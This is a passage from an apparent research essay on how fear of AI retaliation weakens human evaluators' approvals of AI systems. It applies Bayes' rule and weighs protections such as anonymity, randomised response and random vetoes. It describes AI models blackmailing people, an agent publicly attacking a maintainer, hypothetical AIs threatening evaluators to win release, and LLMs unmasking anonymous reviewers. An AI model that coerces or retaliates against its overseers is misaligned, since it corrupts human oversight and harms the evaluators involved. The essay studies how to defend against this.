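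How researchers define blackmail also affects what they find. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an AI model judges whether another model's response is blackmail. The judge's instructions describe blackmail as using personal information as leverage, making threats or setting conditions, and trying to extort something. A response doesn't count if the model only considers blackmail, or only tells an employee's boss about the employee's private life to get the employee fired.

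That is a reasonable definition of blackmail, but the matplotlib agent would probably have passed the test, because it published its attack without first offering to hold back. An AI that punished every refusal but never made a threat could still have a reputation that frightened evaluators. Developers who want to know whether evaluators have reason to be afraid should therefore also count what their systems do to people after a refusal.

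The executive in Anthropic's test was fictional, so the test measured whether models make threats, not how often real evaluators would give in to them. It would be much harder to test the latter ethically.

### Developers' rules on manipulation

Anthropic has published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. Lynch and colleagues quote its rule against "attempting to deceive or manipulate your principal hierarchy", meaning Anthropic and the businesses and people the model is working for. Threatening an Anthropic employee to get her approval would plainly break that rule. Lynch and colleagues also quote a request that Claude behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. They note that OpenAI has published an equivalent document, the Model Spec, but Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini.

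The rule about the principal hierarchy wouldn't cover everyone who might evaluate an AI. Shambaugh wasn't working with the agent that attacked him or giving it instructions, and the same may be true of an outside auditor. People in that position would have to rely on more general rules about how a model treats others.

Rules about an AI's conduct also can't remove fear that its conduct didn't cause. An AI could fully obey such a document and still frighten an evaluator who knows it can read her letters.

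Writing a rule down does not ensure that a model will follow it, as the matplotlib agent's personality file illustrates. If frightened raters give higher scores, training on those scores could teach a model to break its developer's own rule. As a precaution, developers could let raters report, separately from the score, that an answer made them uneasy, and leave the scores of those answers out of training until somebody has read the answers.

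## How much a fearful approval proves

Developers usually don't know which of their evaluators were afraid, though they may suspect that fear produced some of the approvals. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, to work out how much the approvals still prove.

### One approval

In its odds form, the rule is

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before it} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

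The odds here are the probability that the AI is aligned divided by the probability that it is misaligned. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an aligned AI would get this approval divided by the chance that a misaligned one would. If the ratio is 1, the approval doesn't change the odds.

Suppose that a share $f$ of evaluators approve out of fear, whatever they think. The rest approve an aligned AI with probability $a$ and a misaligned one with probability $m$. The likelihood ratio of one approval is then

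$$\frac{f+(1-f)a}{f+(1-f)m}.$$

The table is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for evaluators of AI. It starts from even odds and uses $a = 0.9$ and $m = 0.2$, which makes honest evaluators good but imperfect judges.

| Share approving from fear | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the AI is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 52% |

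Even a little fear makes approval considerably weaker evidence of alignment. If one evaluator in ten is afraid, an aligned AI's chance of approval rises from 90 to 91 per cent, but a misaligned AI's rises from 20 to 28 per cent, so the ratio between them drops from 4.5 to 3.25. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, has a similar example, in which a witness lies about the colour of a ball whenever a die lands on six. The possibility of a lie reduces the factor by which the witness's report multiplies the odds from about 13 to less than 4.

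Blair, Coppock and Moor found that people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 percentage points on average. If fear raised evaluators' approval of an AI by the same amount, from 60 to 74 per cent, then $f$ would be 0.14/0.40, or 0.35, and the ratio would be just under 2. This is only a rough guide, because evaluators might fear an AI much more, or much less, than people fear a president.

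Refusals hold up better. Frightened evaluators never refuse in this model, so every refusal comes from somebody who is answering honestly. Its ratio is

$$\frac{(1-f)(1-a)}{(1-f)(1-m)} = \frac{0.1}{0.8} = 0.125,$$

which takes even odds down to an 11 per cent chance that the AI is aligned. Because $f$ cancels out, a refusal carries this weight at any level of fear below 1, though a frightened panel will produce few refusals.

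All this assumes that people fear aligned and misaligned systems equally. A misaligned AI may well be more frightening, because it is more likely to threaten people. If $f$ is 0.9 for a misaligned AI and 0.1 for an aligned one, the ratio for an approval is 0.91/0.92, so approval is very slight evidence against alignment. A refusal also provides almost no evidence, with a ratio of 0.09/0.08, because hardly anyone dares to refuse the misaligned AI.

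In that situation, the developer would do better to ask evaluators whether they are afraid. Learning that an evaluator is afraid has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so it is slightly stronger evidence than an honest refusal was in the original model. This works only if the evaluator is afraid because of how the AI behaves. If the evaluator would be afraid of any powerful AI, their fear provides no such evidence about this one.

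### When evaluators are afraid together

It is tempting to make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it. That works if fear strikes each evaluator independently. With $f$ at 0.5, ten approvals have a combined ratio of about $1.58^{10}$, or 99. But suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that all ten evaluators are afraid and a 50 per cent chance that none of them is. The ratio is then

$$\frac{0.5+0.5\times 0.9^{10}}{0.5+0.5\times 0.2^{10}} \approx 1.35,$$

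which is less than the 1.58 for a single approval.

Ten honest evaluators would unanimously approve even an aligned AI only about 35 per cent of the time, while ten frightened ones would always do so. So the more evaluators approve unanimously, the more likely it is that they are afraid. In this example the ratio peaks at 1.74 with two approvals and then falls towards 1.

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn and colleagues (2016) worked out the same effect for police line-ups. They drew on experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one about 13 per cent of the time. They then supposed that the police ran one line-up in a hundred so badly that witnesses would choose the suspect nine times out of ten, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses could make his guilt 95 per cent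 certain. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 was that bad, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues think this supports a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if every judge voted to condemn him.

A small chance of shared fear similarly weakens the evidence from a panel's approval. If the chance is 1 per cent, the ratio for unanimous approval peaks at about 58, with five evaluators. If those five were certainly unafraid, the ratio would be more than 1,800.

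A single refusal can greatly strengthen the evidence for the AI or turn it against the AI, depending on who refused. If the ten evaluators are either all afraid or all unafraid, one refusal proves that they are unafraid. The nine approvals then regain their full weight, and the ratio rises from 1.35 to about 95,000. Nobody should take that number literally, because the calculation also assumes that evaluators never make the same mistake. If the person who refused is instead an outsider with no letters for the AI to publish, who would have answered honestly however frightened the others were, the ratio is about 0.17. That is strong evidence against the AI, because hers may have been the only honest verdict.

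Evaluators of the same AI are quite likely to share the same fears. They often work for the same company, so an AI that can read one person's email can probably read everyone's, and they hear the same stories about agents that retaliate. A developer would therefore learn more from a few evaluators in separate organisations, using separate computer systems, than from a large panel in one office. *A defense of Columbo* similarly argues that doubts about reliability can badly weaken one very strong piece of evidence but do little harm to ten weaker pieces, provided the ten are independent.

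### Valid approval and informative approval

An approval is evidence about the AI only if the evaluator would have been less likely to approve a worse one. Its validity as consent depends on why she gave it, so an approval can be informative, valid, both or neither.

Suppose an evaluator has nothing to fear from an AI, tests it herself for a month, and approves its release knowing that she could have stopped it. Her approval is valid consent, and it is also evidence that the AI is aligned. Now suppose a colleague approves every system because she thinks delay is always worse than a bad release. Nobody has threatened or misled her, so the developer has her permission, as far as it was hers to give. But she would have approved a misaligned AI just as readily, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that this AI is aligned.

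Approval that is informative but invalid is harder to picture. Imagine an evaluator who has found a few small faults and would like to hold the release back for a week. She signs because she wrongly believes that the AI would otherwise publish a mildly embarrassing photograph of her. On Dougherty's account her consent is invalid, because fear of an illegitimate penalty caused it. But if she had found anything serious, she would have refused and put up with the embarrassment, so her signature is still evidence that she found nothing serious. If evaluators in her position approved 95 per cent of aligned systems and 50 per cent of misaligned ones, the ratio would be 1.9. (If the AI really had threatened her, the threat would be much better evidence about it than her signature.)

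If an evaluator signs to protect her private letters, and would have signed whatever her tests found, her approval is neither valid consent nor evidence of what the tests found.

All four signatures look the same on the form. To get signatures that are better evidence, a developer has to change the conditions in which people sign. It can do this in several ways, but each improves the evidence only if the evaluator believes it works. If she doesn't, she is as frightened as before, even if the protection is perfect. If she believes in a protection that doesn't work, the developer gets an honest verdict, but she may suffer for it. The next evaluator, having heard what happened to her, will be much harder to reassure.

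### Anonymous verdicts

The simplest way to protect evaluators is to keep them anonymous. *Disparities in Peer Review Tone and the Role of Reviewer Anonymity* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that scientists' anonymous reviews are more candid and sometimes more critical than signed ones.

But leaving off a name no longer reliably hides a writer from an AI. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. With no web access and no list of candidates, the model named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. On a sample of 2,000, a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy to 76 per cent, and the list for a developer's panel might have only ten names.

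The model depended heavily on knowing the person's other writing. It identified none of the reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, which might reassure an evaluator who has published little, though it shouldn't reassure her much if the AI has been reading her email. *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) also showed that a reviewer doesn't need to be well known to be identified. It matched anonymous reviews to the reviewers' own submitted papers, using only the reviews, the papers' titles and abstracts, and the authors' replies to criticism. From a typical pool of about 414 papers, the best version of the method ranked the right one first 56 per cent of the time. An AI could try to match an anonymous verdict to signed test notes in the same way.

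What people say can identify them, as can their writing style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents with web search on partly redacted interviews in which scientists described how they used AI. The agents appear to have correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists they were tested on.

Rewriting an evaluator's text only partly hides who wrote it. When Desai and colleagues had an AI model disguise the style of a set of private reviews, two other models' accuracy at identifying the reviewers fell from about 41 to 15 per cent. A tick in a box would be safer because it has no style to recognise, but the developer would lose the evaluator's reasons. The AI could still identify the evaluator if it can see who was logged in, or if it knows that only one person tested the ability that failed.

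Anonymity can also fail for everyone at once. In November 2025, somebody exploited a software bug to copy the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers reported that outsiders harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes (ICLR, 2025).

### Randomised response

A list experiment protects people by hiding each answer in a total. Randomised response instead mixes honest answers with random ones. In a version adapted for evaluators, each one privately rolls a die. If it lands on one or two, she records an objection whatever she thinks, and otherwise she records her real verdict. Anyone who sees her objection can't tell whether she meant it.

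The developer can still estimate how many evaluators really object. If $c$ is the chance that the die forces an objection and $\lambda$ is the share of evaluators who record one, the estimate is

$$\frac{\lambda - c}{1 - c}.$$

If a die roll makes a third of the evaluators record an objection and the rest answer honestly, then when half of them record an objection, about 25 per cent really object, since (1/2 − 1/3)/(2/3) = 1/4. The die should never force an approval, because a forced approval isn't consent.

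The method works much better with large groups of raters than with small panels. If nobody objects, the standard error is about 2 percentage points with 1,000 people and about 22 with ten. *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique* (Blair, Imai and Zhou, 2015) notes that researchers have seldom applied the method, although it is about half a century old.

A more serious problem is that a frightened evaluator can ignore the die. If she rolls a one, she is supposed to record an objection whether or not she has one, but she can protect herself by approving instead. Once enough people do this, the remaining objections are probably sincere, and the evaluators who recorded them can no longer plausibly blame the die. Chassang and Zehnder (2024) therefore argue in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* that, under fear of retaliation, the method is strategically no different from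 asking directly.

People do break the rules in practice. *Sex, lies, and measurement* (2021) found that many people in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire apparently didn't follow the instructions in surveys about sexual and reproductive health. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau, 2018) describes experiments in which respondents worried that others would take an innocent answer as an admission. Some estimates were lower than those from direct questioning, and some were negative. For example, if every evaluator ignores the die and approves, the formula implies that −50 per cent of them object.

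One advantage of the method for evaluators who distrust the developer is that they roll the die themselves. But an AI that can see the roll through a laptop camera can identify which objections are real, and an evaluator who suspects the AI can see the roll will approve.

### Random vetoes

The recording system can add the noise instead. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a telephone survey that tried this. It asked 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer whether their supervisors had threatened or harassed them. For some workers, the system automatically marked two of every ten responses as complaints, whatever the worker said, so a worker who complained could plausibly deny it.

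Boudreau and colleagues corrected for the automatic complaints and found that reports of physical harassment were 290 per cent higher than under direct questioning, where the rate was 1.5 per cent. Reports of sexual harassment were 271 per cent higher, and reports of threats were 45 per cent higher. Leaving out the names of the worker's team and supervisor, which is closer to ordinary anonymity, made no significant difference.

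For AI evaluations, the system would turn a random share of approvals into refusals and never the reverse, so every recorded approval would be one an evaluator had actually given. If it converts one approval in five, and this reassures evaluators enough to lower $f$ from 0.5 to 0.1, the ratio for an approval rises from 1.58 to 3.25. The ratio for a refusal also rises, from 0.125 to about 0.35, which makes a refusal weaker evidence because many refusals are now random. Fear, by contrast, weakens approvals as evidence and leaves refusals unaffected.

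Random vetoes can block many releases that everyone supports. If a release needs ten approvals and the system independently turns each approval into a veto with a one-in-five chance, only 11 per cent of such releases will get through. Making one random draw for the whole panel would block fewer of them, and treating any veto as a reason for more tests, rather than as the end of the project, would make each block less damaging. When a release is blocked, a panel-wide random veto also hides from the AI whether anyone refused, which anonymity can't do.

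In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014) give a theoretical argument for accepting the drawback. If an organisation acts directly on every complaint, its actions reveal who complained, so a wrongdoer can threaten the people responsible. The researchers suggest encouraging complaints first and increasing enforcement only later, while keeping the noise in the complaints constant. A developer could likewise start by having a recorded refusal trigger a short delay and a retest, then attach more serious consequences once evaluators were using the option to refuse.

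Random vetoes are weaker protection against an AI that doesn't care whom it punishes. Suppose it announces that it will retaliate for every recorded refusal, and each verdict has a separate one-in-five chance of being vetoed. An evaluator who refuses is certain to suffer, while one who approves has a 20 per cent chance of suffering anyway. Approving still spares her 80 per cent of the expected harm, so most of the pressure remains. Random vetoes work best against someone who wants to punish only those who refused, or who would lose credibility by hurting people who had complied.

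Random vetoes also offer no protection if the AI can read the evaluator's original answer or guess it from her notes. And she has to trust the developer to run the system as described, which she wouldn't have to do if she rolled a die herself. An outside auditor could help by confirming the overall rate of random vetoes without revealing which ones they were. Chassang and Zehnder found in laboratory experiments that this kind of noise produced more honest reports than direct questioning. In an earlier version of the work (2019), they conclude that the advantage lasts after people have learned how the system works.

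### Asking before or after the pressure

A developer could ask the evaluator again once the AI no longer has any power over her. Contract law similarly gives little weight to a victim's affirmation of a contract while the threat continues. If the evaluator is no longer afraid, the developer should count only her second verdict, because the first adds nothing to it.

After the ICLR leak, the organisers instead used verdicts from before the pressure began. They froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the bug could be exploited, and gave each paper a new area chair, the person who recommends whether to accept it. In a retrospective, ICLR reports that decisions followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. This is weak evidence, because intimidation could have spoiled a few dozen decisions without visibly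 changing the overall pattern across nearly 14,000 papers. The reset also discarded changes that reviewers had made for good reasons, so the new area chairs had to estimate from the discussion what the final scores would have been.

An evaluator could likewise record a sealed verdict as soon as she finishes her tests, before the AI learns that she has doubts. Sealing can also help when two sides judge each other. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) found that reciprocity distorts the ratings traders give each other on sites such as eBay, and that changing how feedback reaches people can make it more accurate. If an AI writes reports on the staff who evaluate it, the developer should collect those reports before it opens the verdicts.

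The timing of the approval doesn't help an evaluator who was already afraid when the tests began. Waiting until after release to ask her again may not help either, because an AI usually has more reach by then. If she thinks it has kept a copy of her letters, she will approve again. That may be the right choice if the AI can work out from old logs that she wanted to refuse the first time.

### Removing the power to retaliate

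The other methods are meant to hide an evaluator's refusal from the AI, which is unnecessary if the AI can't hurt her. The developer could delete the AI's copies of her letters, cut off its access to her accounts, and stop using its reports to decide her pay. She could then sign her verdict and explain it in full, instead of only ticking a box.

This protection fails if the developer misses a way for the AI to retaliate. An AI that has lost the letters might still be able to publish an attack on her, as an agent did to the matplotlib maintainer, and it would know whom to attack because she had signed her name. Until the developer is confident that it has found every such route, it makes sense to keep refusals private as well.

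The evaluator must also believe that the AI no longer has the power, and a manager's assurance may not convince her. She is more likely to believe it if a security specialist she chooses can inspect the system, or if she tests the AI on a computer that has never held her data.

A majority vote gives a frightened evaluator another reason to approve when she expects the others to, because if they outvote her, she will have opposed an AI that is now connected to the outside world. If one refusal is enough to stop a release, her refusal keeps the AI in its test environment, where it has the least power to hurt her. But the AI then needs to frighten only the people who would have refused, so the developer should take particular care to protect anyone who has expressed doubts.
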